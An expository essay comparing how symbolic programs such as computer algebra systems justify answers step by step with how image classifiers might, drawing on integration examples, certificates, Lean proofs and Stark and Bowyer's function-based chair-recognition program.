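# Can an image classifier justify its decisions step by step, as a symbolic program can?

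## The question and the terms it needs

A computer algebra system works on formulas as well as numbers. Given the integral of 2x(x² + 1)³ from 0 to 1, it returns 15/4, and a user can follow a short argument for why. Substituting u = x² + 1 gives du = 2x dx and changes the limits from 0 and 1 to 1 and 2. The problem becomes the integral of u³ from 1 to 2, which is (16 − 1)/4. Each step follows from the one before it by a proven rule of calculus.

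An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "chair". Here too, a user might reasonably ask why the program returned that label. The computer could print every operation that led to it, which would be an answer in one sense, but the printout would be an enormous list of multiplications and additions with no reference to a seat or a leg. Whether a classifier can supply anything closer to the argument about the integral depends partly on how classifiers work and partly on what counts as an answer to "why", a word that people who study explanation have used in several senses.

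### Rules and coefficients

The algebra system is a symbolic program because it applies explicit rules to expressions whose parts have stated meanings. A programmer wrote the rule that turns u³ into u⁴/4 and can point to it in the program. In their Turing Award lecture, *Deep Learning for AI*, Bengio, LeCun and Hinton describe the tradition behind such programs as one of hand-designed rules of inference that operate on hand-designed symbolic expressions. The tradition extends well beyond mathematics. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on drugs for infections, drew its conclusions from rules supplied by medical experts. A user could respond to a conclusion with the command HOW and get back the rules that had led to it (Preece 2018, *Asking 'Why' in AI*).

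The builders of a modern image classifier train it instead of writing rules for recognizing objects such as chairs. *Deep learning* (LeCun, Bengio and Hinton, 2015) describes the procedure for a program that is to distinguish houses, cars, people and pets. The builders collect a large set of pictures and label each with its category. The program takes in a picture and computes one score per category. A formula then measures how far these scores are from the desired ones, in which the right category scores highest, and the program changes its internal numbers to reduce the error. It repeats this process with other pictures. The adjustable numbers are the coefficients, which most of the literature calls weights, and *Deep learning* likens them to knobs that set how input turns into output.

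A coefficient is easy to confuse with the numbers it multiplies. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 0.6 and the coefficient linking it to a later sum is 1.5, so the pixel adds 0.9 to that sum. The brightness depends on the photograph, but the coefficient stays at 1.5 for every photograph unless the classifier is trained further.

In 2012 a trained network almost halved the error rate in the ImageNet competition, which required programs to sort photographs into a thousand classes. Bengio and colleagues credit the win partly to a training set of more than a million labelled images. They estimate that a label for one of N categories conveys on average at most log₂ N bits of information, or about ten bits for a thousand categories. The label "chair" on a training photograph specifies only which class should have scored highest, not why. The network therefore learns to tell chairs from stools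 without anyone stating the difference to it. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, had already complained that such knowledge is inaccessible from outside the network.

### Four kinds of answer to "why"

A **trace** is the complete record of the operations a program carried out on one input. Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* includes part of a trace, translated into English, from the Digitalis Advisor, an MIT program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis. The patient has myxedema, a thyroid disorder. Roughly, the user reported myxedema, and the program added it to one list of conditions, deleted it from another, set a "factor of reduction" to 0.67, and added myxedema to the reasons for reduction. The record is accurate, but Swartout thought it more likely to confuse a physician than to help,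 because most of the steps are record keeping and the one thing a physician would care about, that the dose is about to go down, is only implied by the 0.67.

A **derivation** is a sequence of statements in which each follows from earlier ones by a stated rule. The argument about u is a derivation. A trace is not, because it consists of operations that were performed, such as deleting an item from a list, and these can't be true or false the way statements can.

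A **certificate** lets a person check an answer without knowing how the program found it. For the integral, the formula (x² + 1)⁴/4 is a certificate. Differentiating it gives back 2x(x² + 1)³, and its values at 1 and 0 are 4 and 1/4, which differ by 15/4. This check works even if the program guessed the formula. In *Certifying Algorithms*, McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues (2010) say they know of more than a hundred algorithms that produce a certificate with every output. They introduce the idea with the problem of deciding whether the dots in a diagram can be coloured red and green so that every line joins a red dot to a green one. An ordinary program returns only "yes" or "no", which in their view tells the user nothing more about the diagram. A classifier that returns only a label leaves its user in much the same position. For a "yes", a certifying program also returns a colouring, which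 anyone can check. For a "no", it returns a closed loop made of an odd number of lines. Colours have to alternate along the loop, so the starting dot would need to be both red and green. The loop is enough to show that this diagram can't be coloured, so the user doesn't need to know that every uncolourable diagram contains one.

A **faithful** account describes what actually produced the answer, as opposed to a plausible story. A program can evaluate the integral as 15/4 without introducing u, by multiplying out the bracket to get 2x⁷ + 6x⁵ + 6x³ + 2x and integrating the four terms to get 1/4 + 1 + 3/2 + 1. Explaining that result by substitution would prove it correct but misdescribe how the program got it.

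The same gap can occur with pictures, where it is harder to see. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph of a chair at a dining table "chair", and the explanation given is "because it has a seat and four legs". If covering the seat and legs leaves the label unchanged but covering the table changes it, the explanation correctly describes the chair but misstates what the classifier's label depended on.

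Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021) call this property explanation accuracy in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the US standards institute NIST. They distinguish it from decision accuracy, which is whether the system got the answer right. A system can accurately explain how it reached a wrong answer, or give a made-up explanation for a right one. The report also allows a faithful account to omit detail, since a complete one may be useless to most readers. That is sensible, but someone still has to judge how much an account can omit before it stops describing the process.

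### The output and the claim

Someone who asks why a classifier labeled a photograph "chair" may want a justification of the output, meaning a demonstration that the program returns that label for that picture. Or they may want a justification of the claim, meaning a reason to believe that the picture shows a chair.

In algebra, people seldom need to separate the record of how a program reached its answer from a proof that the answer is correct. A rule is sound if it never leads from true statements to a false one. When a program applies only sound rules, the record of how it arrived at 15/4 also proves that the integral equals 15/4.

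It does so only if the program applies the rules as its designers intended, and programs have bugs. McConnell and colleagues point out that proving an algorithm correct falls far short of guaranteeing that an implementation of it is correct. *Certifying Algorithms*, a set of lecture slides by Mehlhorn, shows version 4.2 of the commercial system Mathematica failing on a small optimisation problem in whole numbers. *An Introduction to Certifying Algorithms* (Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues, 2011) describes a better documented case. In 1991 the software library LEDA gained a test for whether a given diagram can be drawn with no two lines crossing. Two years later a researcher sent its developers, Mehlhorn and Stefan Näher, a diagram that the test had declared impossible to draw this way, along with a drawing that did it. They needed some days to find the bug. A trace of that run would have completely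 justified "impossible" as the program's output, even though the claim was false. The two developers concluded that a program should justify its answers in a way its user can easily check.

Symbols and rules are also not enough to connect a program's output to a claim. The Digitalis Advisor consisted of explicit rules, one of which cut the dose when a patient's blood calcium was high. The program could list the steps it took in applying this rule, but it could not state the medical reason, which is that high calcium and digitalis both make the heart prone to the same dangerous disturbances of rhythm. In *XPLAIN*, Swartout (1983) reserves the word "justification" for explanations of why a program's actions are reasonable given the principles of its subject. He observes that a program can perform well with no record of those principles, much as one can bake a cake from a recipe without knowing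 what the baking powder is for. Algebra is special because the rules of integration have proofs. The calcium rule rests on medical evidence, which the programmers knew but did not record in the Digitalis Advisor.

In image recognition, justifying the output by showing that it was computed correctly does not justify the label. *Generating Visual Explanations* (Hendricks, Akata and colleagues, 2016) used a classifier for 200 species of North American birds that was 84 percent accurate, so it misnamed about one picture in six. The arithmetic is as complete and correct for those mistakes as for the successes, and anyone who runs the same coefficients on the same pixels will get the same wrong name. Since every label has a justification of this kind, it cannot help to distinguish the right labels from the wrong ones.

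Hendricks and colleagues make a closely related distinction. An "introspection" explanation describes how the network arrived at its output, for example that a bird is a western grebe because filter 2, one of the network's pattern detectors, has a high activation. A "justification" explanation cites visible evidence, such as the bird's red eyes. Their system writes justifications because, they argue, these are more useful to people who know little about computer vision. A red eye is decent evidence, because it helps to distinguish a western grebe from a Laysan albatross. But the part of the system that writes the sentence receives the predicted species as an input, so it can mention the red eye whether or not the eye affected the prediction.

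Writers on automated decisions about people draw a similar distinction but expect more of a justification. Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) discuss French university admissions in *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*. For them, an explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives reasons meant to make it acceptable to the person concerned. In *Justifiability and AI*, Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026) borrow a distinction from the philosophy of action between motivating reasons, which move an agent to act, and normative reasons, which make the act right. They give the example of an American appeals court judge, who examines whether the trial judge's stated reasons are sound and does not try to discover the trial judge's true motives. Admissions decisions and court rulings need reasons of fairness and law, whereas the label "chair"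 needs only evidence about what is in the photograph. The label is a useful case because it is simpler.

Babic and colleagues also argue that people can trust something without understanding it. Physicians rely on paracetamol, although its mechanism is still not fully clear, because they trust the trials that tested it and the institutions behind those trials. Similarly, if a classifier has labelled 84% of pictures correctly, we have some reason to believe its next label without looking inside the network. This track record is a kind of justification for the label, but it is the same for every picture, so it does not help us identify the roughly one in six that the classifier gets wrong.

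Biran and McKeown, in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, set a harder test. They generated justifications in ordinary language for people without training in machine learning and measured how well these readers could then judge whether a prediction was accurate. The justifications helped significantly. A chain of reasoning about a photograph should pass a similar test. It should give a reason that is specific to that photograph and that would have been missing or visibly weak if the label had been wrong.

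Researchers have tried four ways to get such a chain. They search a trained network for steps that are already there. They build classifiers that must predict named intermediate properties, such as "has a seat", before assigning a label. They prompt models that handle both images and text to write out reasons. And they prove mathematical facts about a single decision, for example that no pixel change smaller than a certain size would alter the label.

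## What a symbolic algebra system can show for its answer

Computer algebra systems usually find integrals by methods other than the textbook rules a student would use. In Mathematica, one body of code finds the answer, and separate code produces the steps that its maker shows to students. Both can be mathematically sound, because an integral usually has more than one derivation.

### One integral, two derivations

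Integrating x cos x is a standard exercise. A student would use integration by parts, which replaces one integral with another that may be easier: ∫ u dv = uv − ∫ v du.

1. Choose u = x and dv = cos x dx. Then du = dx, and v = sin x because the integral of cosine is sine.
2. Integration by parts turns ∫ x cos x dx into x sin x − ∫ sin x dx.
3. The integral of sine is −cos x, so the answer is x sin x + cos x. (Adding any constant gives another correct answer.)

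A program can reach the same formula without integrating anything. It starts from a guess about the shape of the answer:

F(x) = (ax + b) sin x + (cx + d) cos x

Here a, b, c and d are unknown numbers. They are coefficients in the ordinary algebraic sense, not a network's learned ones, and the program solves for them afresh for each integral. By the product rule, the derivative of the guess is

F′(x) = (a − d − cx) sin x + (ax + b + c) cos x

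and this has to equal x cos x. There is no x sin x in the target, so c = 0. The target has exactly one x cos x, so a = 1. It has no plain cos x, so b + c = 0 and therefore b = 0. It has no plain sin x, so a − d = 0 and d = 1. Putting these numbers into the guess gives x sin x + cos x again.

The two derivations have almost no steps in common, and someone who received only the final formula could not tell which one a program had used. Differentiation confirms the formula either way, since its derivative is sin x + x cos x − sin x, which is x cos x. Wolfram Research, the company behind Mathematica, uses the same relationship to look for bugs. *The Internals of the Wolfram System* describes automated tests that generate random expressions for pairs of opposite functions, such as integration and differentiation.

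This kind of certificate has limits, even in calculus. Many formulas have the same derivative, so the check cannot single out one of them. For the integral of 1/x + 1/x², a program might return log x − 1/x or the equivalent (x log x − 1)/x, depending on its internal method. The check also requires the program to recognise that the difference between two complicated expressions is zero. No algorithm can do this for every expression, as Norman and Jeffrey note in *Software for indefinite integration* (2024).

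A symbolic algebra system doesn't always produce an antiderivative that the user can differentiate to check an integral. According to Wolfram's *Some Notes on Internal Implementation*, Mathematica evaluates many definite integrals by Mellin transforms, which can give the value without first finding an antiderivative. Mathematica's ordinary primality test returns only a yes or a no, and a user who wants an explicit certificate of primality has to run a much slower package.

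### Where the displayed steps come from

Mathematica's integration function, Integrate, works more like the coefficient matching above than like integration by parts. Wolfram says that hand calculation relies on many tricks, while Integrate uses a fairly small number of systematic procedures. These find the most general form of the integral, differentiate it and solve for the unknown numbers. They need no special cleverness, but they often produce "immensely complicated algebraic expressions" on the way to a short answer.

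Wolfram's Integrate function uses an extended version of the Risch algorithm for a wide class of integrals. The algorithm dates from 1969 and takes more than 100 pages to describe in full. Blake (2021), a Wolfram developer, reports in *New Methods for Computing Algebraic Integrals* that no computer algebra system has completely implemented the algorithm's harder case, which deals with roots of polynomials. The code for Integrate fills about 500 pages in Wolfram's language and 600 pages in C.

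Students who want to see the working usually go to Wolfram|Alpha, the company's question-answering website. It gets the answer from Integrate, but its step-by-step solutions "use completely different integration techniques", according to its *Online Integral Calculator* page. These are textbook techniques such as substitution, integration by parts and partial fractions.

A symbolic algebra system could show its steps by tracing the algorithm it ran and printing what it did. According to a blog post by Wolfram (2017), this would work for most derivatives, because the software differentiates much as people do, by looking up one identity after another. For integrals, the trace would usually record a calculation that nobody would attempt by hand. The company therefore wrote separate code that looks for substitutions and similar methods, and had people with PhDs review the solutions for accuracy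 and readability. A student who asks for the steps gets a correct derivation, but usually not the one that produced the answer.

Programs that integrate by explicit textbook rules are older than Mathematica. Slagle (1961) wrote one, SAINT, for his doctorate at MIT under Marvin Minsky, and described it in *A heuristic program that solves symbolic integration problems in freshman calculus*. SAINT performed at roughly the level of a good first-year student and used many of the same methods, including rules of thumb about what to try next. In 2004 Blake began writing a step-by-step integrator with around 350 rules, enough for more than 99% of the integrals in calculus textbooks. He sent it to Wolfram, which hired him, and Wolfram|Alpha was still using the program to compute integrals in 2021.

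Rubi, short for rule-based integrator, takes this approach much further. Albert Rich developed it for more than 15 years, until his death in 2023. Rubi's website gives the number of rules as over 6,700, while Norman and Jeffrey, who examined a copy of the rule files, put it at almost 7,500. Each rule has a formula and the conditions under which it applies. The program rewrites the integral using a rule that fits it, and repeats this until no integral sign is left. If a user asks, Rubi shows the steps that produced the answer, with the number of each rule it applied so that the user can look the rule up.

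A program restricted to readable rules need not be much weaker than one that can use any algorithm, at least for indefinite integrals. Rubi's developers report that it easily beats Mathematica and Maple, another commercial system, on a suite of more than 72,000 problems. However, they wrote the suite, and they deduct marks for unnecessarily long answers, which Rubi's rules aim to avoid. Norman and Jeffrey cite a less partisan test by an independent website, which ran nine systems on 106,812 integrals. The commercial systems did best, and Rubi was the only free system that did not do clearly worse.

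MACSYMA, a powerful algebra system that MIT began developing in the late 1960s, returned answers without reasons. *History*, a draft chapter on explanation in expert systems, states that MACSYMA had nothing approaching an explanation system and was not presented as having one. The chapter makes this point in a single sentence and gives no evidence for it.

*A Review of Macsyma* (Fateman, 1982), written by one of the system's original contributors, describes the input language, the display, three pattern matchers and the documentation, but no command that explains an answer. This is indirect evidence that Macsyma had no such command. Fateman also recalls, with some irony, that one advantage of leaving the method of integration out of the manual was that programmers could change the algorithm without telling anyone.

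The closest thing to a counterexample is the MACSYMA Advisor, which Genesereth describes in *An Automated Consultant for MACSYMA*. It talked in English with users who were having trouble. It was separate from MACSYMA, with its own database, and it worked from a model of what the user knew and was trying to do. It could help someone who had misused a command, which is different from explaining how MACSYMA had found an integral. The claim in *History* is probably right, although Fateman never says so outright.

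### Learned programs that can show their steps

People wrote the rules in all of these programs, but neural networks that do mathematics show that programs trained on examples can give derivations too. What a system with a neural network can give besides its answer depends on how much of the mathematics the network does.

Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, trained a network to do the whole integration as a kind of translation. It reads a formula as a string of symbols and writes out the integral, with no steps in between. Because differentiation is easy, they made training examples by differentiating random functions, storing each derivative as the question and the original function as the answer. On 500 test problems made in the same way, the network's top answer was right 98.4% of the time, and at least one of its ten best answers was right 99.6% of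 the time. Mathematica, with 30 seconds per problem, solved 84.0%.

The comparison favors the network because the test problems resembled its training examples. Lample and Charton also made problems by generating random functions and integrating them with SymPy, an open-source algebra system. A network trained only on problems made by differentiating random functions solved 27.5% of these, even with fifty attempts at each. *Tree-Based Deep Learning for Ranking Symbolic Integration Algorithms* (2025) notes that the comparison with Mathematica counted timeouts and wrong answers as the same kind of failure. On some problems, the commercial systems timed out and only the network gave a wrong formula. The difference matters because users can see a timeout but may not notice that a formula is wrong.

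A user can find out whether the network's integral is correct by differentiating it. Lample and Charton checked every output this way, and they acknowledge that the assurance comes from the external algebra software, not the network. When an answer passes, the user has a complete justification for it, even though the network showed no working. An image classifier also shows no working, but a user has no test like differentiation for the label "chair".

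Ünsal, Gehr and Vechev's *AlphaIntegrator* (2024) gives the network a smaller task. The network takes an integral and proposes a move, which consists of the part of the expression to work on, the rule to apply and any choices the rule requires. For x cos x, it might propose integration by parts with u = x. A symbolic engine then carries out the move and returns the new expression, and the process repeats until no integral sign remains. If a move is invalid, the engine leaves the expression unchanged. The network can therefore waste time, but it can't introduce a false step unless the engine has a bug.

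The network was tiny, with about ten million coefficients, and it learned from 42.5 million integration steps, mostly from SymPy's step-by-step solver. On 10,000 new expressions, it solved 87.3%, against 83.3% for SymPy. It also chose its moves better than SymPy, exploring an average of 12.9 expressions per solved problem, against 25.6.

The division of labour also made AlphaIntegrator more reliable on small variations of a problem. When the task was to integrate k₁ cos(k₂x) for random whole numbers k₁ and k₂, Lample and Charton's network failed 20.7% of the time even with ten tries, while AlphaIntegrator never failed with five. Ünsal and colleagues attribute this mainly to arithmetic. The answer contains the fraction k₁/k₂, which Lample and Charton's network had to compute itself, whereas AlphaIntegrator's network only has to recognise the pattern and select the rule.

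AlphaIntegrator's output is a real derivation, and it is faithful in that the listed steps are the ones that turned the question into the answer. It leaves out the dead ends and the reason the network proposed a particular substitution, which depends on the ten million coefficients. Textbook proofs also seldom mention what made the writer think of the key step.

Language models now write derivations far longer than the derivation of any integral. Many of them use Lean, a proof assistant in which people or programs write theorems and proofs in a formal language. They usually write a proof as a sequence of tactics, commands that each replace the current goal with simpler ones. A small core program called the kernel then checks the finished proof.

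*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) describes a large project to rewrite a published proof of the theorem in a form that Lean could check. MIP\* = RE is a result in theoretical computer science about what a questioner can verify by interrogating parties who share entangled quantum particles. Agents built on language models wrote all the Lean code. People planned the work with them, set their objectives and resolved discrepancies with the published paper. Lean accepted the proof, and automated audits confirmed that the selected parts relied only on standard axioms and had no unproven steps.

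The kernel could not check whether the formal theorem meant the same as the published one. A valid proof may prove the wrong thing if, for example, a definition contains an extra assumption. The team and a coauthor of the published work therefore read the main theorem and every definition it relied on, down to Lean's most basic terms. *AIProver* (2026) makes the same division in general terms. Lean can certify that a proof is well formed and complete, but a separate judge must decide whether the formal statement matches the original theorem and whether the formal proof follows the original strategy.

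Even after all these checks, a reader can learn very little from the proof about how the agents found it or what went on inside the model. The finished file would be the same whether they got every lemma right at the first attempt or after a thousand failures, and whether they worked out a step or remembered something similar from their training data. The reader can still be very confident that the theorem is true, because the proof is sufficient without its history.

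### Five requirements for a readable chain

A readable chain of reasoning, whether it is about an integral or a photograph, should have

1. steps with stated meanings,
2. rules that a person can check one at a time,
3. premises that the reader can verify,
4. a length that a person can survey, and
5. faithfulness to what produced the answer.

The worked integral shows most clearly why stated meanings are needed. Each line is an equation, so a reader can ask whether it is true. A reader can't ask this about a number inside Lample and Charton's network, because no one has said what the number stands for. In an algebra system, even functions that few students will have met, such as those that appear midway through one of Integrate's calculations, have exact definitions.

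A reader who can check each rule separately can trust a long chain of rules without understanding the whole program. Readers can check a Rubi rule by differentiating both sides, and the other 6,700 rules don't affect the result. Nobody outside Wolfram can check Integrate's rules separately. Norman and Jeffrey complain that the techniques in existing systems are hidden in large bodies of code that users of commercial systems cannot read and users of open-source systems cannot easily follow.

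Rubi only partly meets the requirement. The order of its rules can affect how well it performs, and the rules call helper functions that have very few comments. Norman and Jeffrey also found that a single rule could cover well over a thousand cases when they wrote out every form of expression it matches.

Premises need checking because a good rule gives bad results when its conditions do not hold. The rule that turns xⁿ into xⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1) fails when n = −1, since it would divide by zero. Fateman shows how MACSYMA could make this kind of mistake. He sets a + b = c and, through a few legitimate steps, reaches −a(c − b − a) = b(c − b − a). He then tells the program to divide both sides by c − b − a, and it returns −a = b, which implies that any two numbers add up to zero. Every line looks like ordinary algebra, but c − b − a is zero by the definition of c, and MACSYMA did not check for this before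 dividing.

A reader can catch an error in an algebraic derivation because everything needed to check it is on the page. The only premise besides the rules of algebra is the formula the user typed in. Photographs are harder because even a program that derived "chair" from explicit rules would first have to establish that the picture contains something like a seat.

Keeping explanations short enough to follow was already a problem for MYCIN, a medical program whose users could ask which rules had led to a conclusion. According to *History*, a separate module called TEIRESIAS produced these explanations. Its designers worried that a full chain of rules would bury the important step in trivial detail, so they let users choose the level of detail. The module treated certain steps as contributing nothing to the explanation and gave more weight to doubtful ones. This was clever for medicine but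 would be useless in algebra, where every valid step is certain. Wolfram|Alpha instead shows the main steps as an outline and puts the details behind buttons.

Integrate's own calculations are often too long to serve as explanations. Machine-checked proofs can also explain little, even when they are short. *Expected Value Alignment for Generative Reward Modeling in Formal Mathematics Verification* (2026) points out that a terse Lean tactic may be valid but contain little natural-language explanation. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) explains that Lean will verify a tactic that contributes nothing to finishing the proof, so a reader who wants to know why the theorem holds still has to work out which steps matter.

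Wolfram|Alpha's step-by-step integrals are usually not faithful to the actual computation, because Wolfram wanted them to be readable. A faithful record of Integrate would be too long and too strange for a student. Rubi shows that steps can be both faithful and readable when the program itself works by readable rules, but one person spent more than 15 years assembling those rules for a single branch of calculus.

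An algebra system does little harm by showing steps other than the ones it used, because a student who follows the steps shown has a proof that the answer is right. An explanation of a photograph's label is seldom a proof, so someone deciding whether to trust the classifier on the next photograph needs to know what the label depended on.

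## A program that derives "chair" from rules

In 1991 Louise Stark and Kevin Bowyer, computer scientists at the University of South Florida, published a program that decides whether an object is a chair by working out whether a person could sit on it. The program tests the object's three-dimensional shape, checking, for example, whether some surface is at a good height for a seat. It then returns a label such as "arm chair" and identifies the parts that serve as seat, back and arms. It has no stored model of any particular chair. Bowyer writes in *Object Recognition Based on Functionality* that, as far as he and Stark knew, it was the first working system to recognise objects from a purely functional definition.

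### Arches and cups

Around 1970, Patrick Winston at MIT wrote a program that learned to recognise structures built from toy blocks. It described them by their parts and how the parts fit together. *Vision and Description*, by Minsky and Seymour Papert, describes how the program learns what an arch is from four scenes. The first is an arch, and the program stores a description of two standing blocks with a third resting on them. In the second, the standing blocks touch. The teacher says that this is not an arch, so the program adds a condition that they must not touch. The third is not an arch either. Its top block is unsupported, so the program now requires support. The fourth is an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick. The program finds the smallest class it knows that contains both bricks and wedges, which is "prism", and then accepts any prism as the top.

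This program learned from examples, as an image classifier does, but each example changed its description in a way a person can read. Its weakness was that it described objects only by their structure. In *Functions and Frames in the Learning of Structures*, Freiling (1973) pointed out that a television can stand on a table or a shelf, which have little structure in common. He suggested describing an arch by its use, as something to pass through, and representing it as a hole with solid material on three sides. But he did not generally want to define classes by function alone, since people can also walk through an office building.

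Winston later took up function himself. Winston, Binford and colleagues (1982), in *Learning Physical Descriptions from Functional Definitions, Examples, and Precedents*, argued that it is easier to tell a vision system what things are for than what they look like. The best-known example from this work is a cup, which Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, set out as a derivation. They define a cup as anything that is liftable, stable and an open vessel, and they connect these properties to its shape and weight with three rules:

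- A light object with a handle is liftable.
- An object with a flat bottom is stable.
- An object with a hollow that points upward is an open vessel.

A program can derive that an object is a cup from the facts that it is light and has a handle, a flat bottom and an upward-pointing hollow. The object in the example also has a colour and an owner, Edgar. The derivation uses neither fact, so the program can leave both out of a general description of cups.

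Mitchell and colleagues call such an explanation a proof. Winston's own program had no general rules, so it made a weaker argument by analogy. It inferred that a flat bottom would make the cup stable because it makes a brick stable, and that a handle would make the cup liftable because it makes a suitcase liftable.

Even with general rules, the proof is only as reliable as the rules and the facts. One rule in *Prolog EBG*, a version of the example in the programming language Prolog, is that small things are light, which is false of a small lump of lead. The facts are a bigger problem, because a person has already entered that the object has a handle and a flat bottom, and identifying those features is most of the work of recognising a cup. Stark and Bowyer's program had to find the useful parts of a chair itself.

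### Five tests

The program's input is a list of corner points and the flat faces that join them, like the file a designer would produce with computer-aided design (CAD) software. Sizes are in real units, so an object can be too big or too small to sit on. The program examines the shape with five kinds of test:

- **Relative orientation** measures the angle between two surfaces. A seat should be roughly parallel to the ground, and an upright back roughly perpendicular to the seat.
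- **Dimensions** checks width, depth, area and height above the ground.
- **Stability** checks that the object will not tip over, either empty or with someone on it.
- **Proximity** checks that two surfaces are in the right places relative to each other. A back has to be close to the seat, above it and roughly centred on it.
- **Clearance** checks for free space, such as room for a sitter's torso above the seat and legs in front of it.

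The program tests stability with elementary physics. It finds the points where the object touches the ground and takes the smallest convex region that contains them all. The object stands if its centre of mass lies above this region. To allow for a sitter, the program places a weight at various points on the seat and repeats the check with each new centre of mass. Suppose a 5 kg chair has its centre of mass 20 cm behind its front legs, and a 75 kg person sits on an overhanging part of the seat, 5 cm in front of those legs. The combined centre of mass is (75 × 5 − 5 × 20)/80, or about 3.4 cm, in front of the legs, so the chair tips.

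The program combines these tests into functions with names such as "provides sittable surface". It classifies an object as a conventional chair if the object provides a sittable surface and stable support. If the object also provides back support, it is a straight back chair, and if it provides arm support as well, it is an arm chair. Separate branches cover lounge chairs, high chairs and the Balans chair, which has a knee rest that takes some of the sitter's weight.

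### An armchair, step by step

Stark and Bowyer published a trace of the program's work on a simple armchair. The program starts by listing every flat surface, and every group of surfaces in the same plane, as a possible seat. It then proceeds as follows.

1. **Size.** It keeps surfaces that are wide and deep enough to support a person but not so large that they could be a couch or a table top. The survivors include the back, the top of the seat and the underside of the seat.
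2. **Orientation.** A seat must be parallel to the ground. This test removes none of the three, because the program can turn the object. For each surface that isn't level, it calculates the rotation that would make it so.
3. **Height.** With each surface turned to face upward, the program checks how high it would be. The back fails, because no part of the chair could hold it up at the right height. The top and underside of the seat remain.
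4. **Clearance.** Both surfaces have enough free space above and in front, so both still count as sittable.
5. **Stability.** The underside could serve as a seat only if the chair were upside down, and the program cannot confirm that the chair would then stand firmly. Only the top of the seat is left, and the object is now a conventional chair.
6. **Back support.** The program looks for a surface perpendicular to the seat, close to it, centred on it and unobstructed. It finds one, which also settles which way the chair faces.
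7. **Arm support.** It looks for surfaces parallel to the seat, close to it on either side, with clear space above. It finds one pair and labels the object an arm chair.

The program then tries the remaining branches, which all fail. For instance, the armchair is not a Balans chair because it has nowhere to rest one's knees.

This trace is also close to being a derivation. Its steps produced the label, and most of them are statements about the armchair that a reader could check with a tape measure and a protractor. There are few enough steps to read in a couple of minutes. The Digitalis Advisor's trace hid its one medically important step among steps for keeping lists, but here the tests the program ran are nearly the same as the reasons for its label.

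### Mistakes that people can argue with

Several people designed 101 test objects and used their intuition to decide which were chairs. The program accepted 37 of the 38 chairs and rejected 46 of the 63 other objects, so it agreed with the designers on 83 of the 101.

The program missed only one chair, which had no continuous surface within the permitted range of widths and depths. Unlike a network's coefficients, these limits each have a name and a unit, so anyone who thinks the chair was wrongly excluded can look them up and propose different ones.

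The program wrongly accepted 17 objects as chairs. One was a trash can. Upside down, it has a flat top of about the right size and height and stands firmly, so the program classed it as a conventional chair. Other objects passed as straight back chairs because in some position they had a seat, a stable base and something to lean against.

It is hard to find a false step in the reasoning about the trash can, because a person could sit on it. The weak point is the last rule, which classifies anything that provides a sittable surface and stable support as a chair. Several repairs are possible, but each has a drawback. The program could consider objects only in the position it finds them in, but then it would reject a chair lying on its side. It could require a back, but this would not exclude the objects that passed as straight back chairs.

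The same problem appeared when the two researchers extended the program to other furniture and tested it on more than 250 objects. *Indexing Function-Based Categories for Generic Recognition* (Stark and Bowyer, 1992) reports that the program's results largely agreed with human judgement. The biggest disagreements were over objects that people would not usually call furniture but that could serve as furniture in some unusual position. These cases seem to justify Freiling's reluctance to define classes by function alone.

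### Where the chain stops

The program's readable steps begin with a CAD file that describes a solid object perfectly, much as an algebra system begins with an exact formula. A photograph provides only brightness and colour from one viewpoint. The seat may hide the back legs, and a doll's chair close to the camera can look the same as a full-sized chair farther away. Getting from pixels to surfaces is a large part of recognising a chair, and Stark and Bowyer left it for later. They planned to try models built from several photographs, then incomplete models like those one photograph might provide. Some later programs use learned detectors to find the parts, so their reasoning depends on a neural network's output.

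Even a perfect description of an object's shape omits properties that matter to a sitter. The program assumes that every object has uniform density and doesn't check what it is made of, so it would accept a cardboard model of a chair. Stark (1994), in *Recognizing Object Function Through Reasoning About 3-D Shape and Dynamic Physical Properties*, describes a partial remedy. The program first analyzes the shape and then plans a series of test pushes to see whether the parts deform. These tests aren't possible with a photograph.

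The program's limits on seat height and other dimensions are also based on outside research in ergonomics, the study of how to fit equipment to human bodies. The limits are reasonable, but the evidence for them is in a handbook rather than in the program, as with the calcium rule in the Digitalis Advisor. They also describe typical people, and a seat too high for one person may suit another.

The program combines the results of its tests into an overall score for each kind of chair. Each test returns a number from zero to one for how well a surface fits a requirement. Unlike an equation, the score needs a cutoff before anyone can call the object a chair. It measures how well the parts fit the ergonomic requirements, not the probability that the object is a chair. Bowyer's list includes a 1995 paper on learning the functions that turn measurements into scores. If these functions are learned,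 part of the program's knowledge comes from examples, but each function still belongs to a named requirement such as seat height.

### Whether "chair" has a definition

The program's last step needs a definition of "chair", and there may not be a good one. Better cameras would not have stopped the program from classifying the trash can as a chair.

In *The Function of Structures*, a section of his book *The Society of Mind*, Minsky recommends describing a chair by both its structure and its use, with details of how each part serves the human body. A list of parts isn't enough, because many chairs don't divide into legs, a back and a seat. Minsky finds little that all chairs have in common except their intended use, but "something you can sit upon" seems inadequate too. Stark and Bowyer cited Minsky as an inspiration, and their rules about backs and arms are roughly what he had in mind.

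A rule about "intended use" would exclude the trash can, since nobody made it to be a seat. But intentions are not part of an object's shape. A program can sometimes guess them, as people do, but then it is weighing evidence about a designer rather than deriving a label from geometry.

Other writers doubted that any definition would work. The novelist H. G. Wells said in a 1903 talk, reprinted as an appendix to *A Modern Utopia* (1905), that with a good joiner's help he could defeat any definition of a chair. The philosopher Max Black later imagined an exhibition with a Chippendale chair at one end, a shapeless lump of wood at the other, and thousands of exhibits in between, each barely different from its neighbours. A program with a fixed limit on seat width or height has to stop classifying exhibits as chairs at some point along the row, and no visitor would see a reason to stop there.

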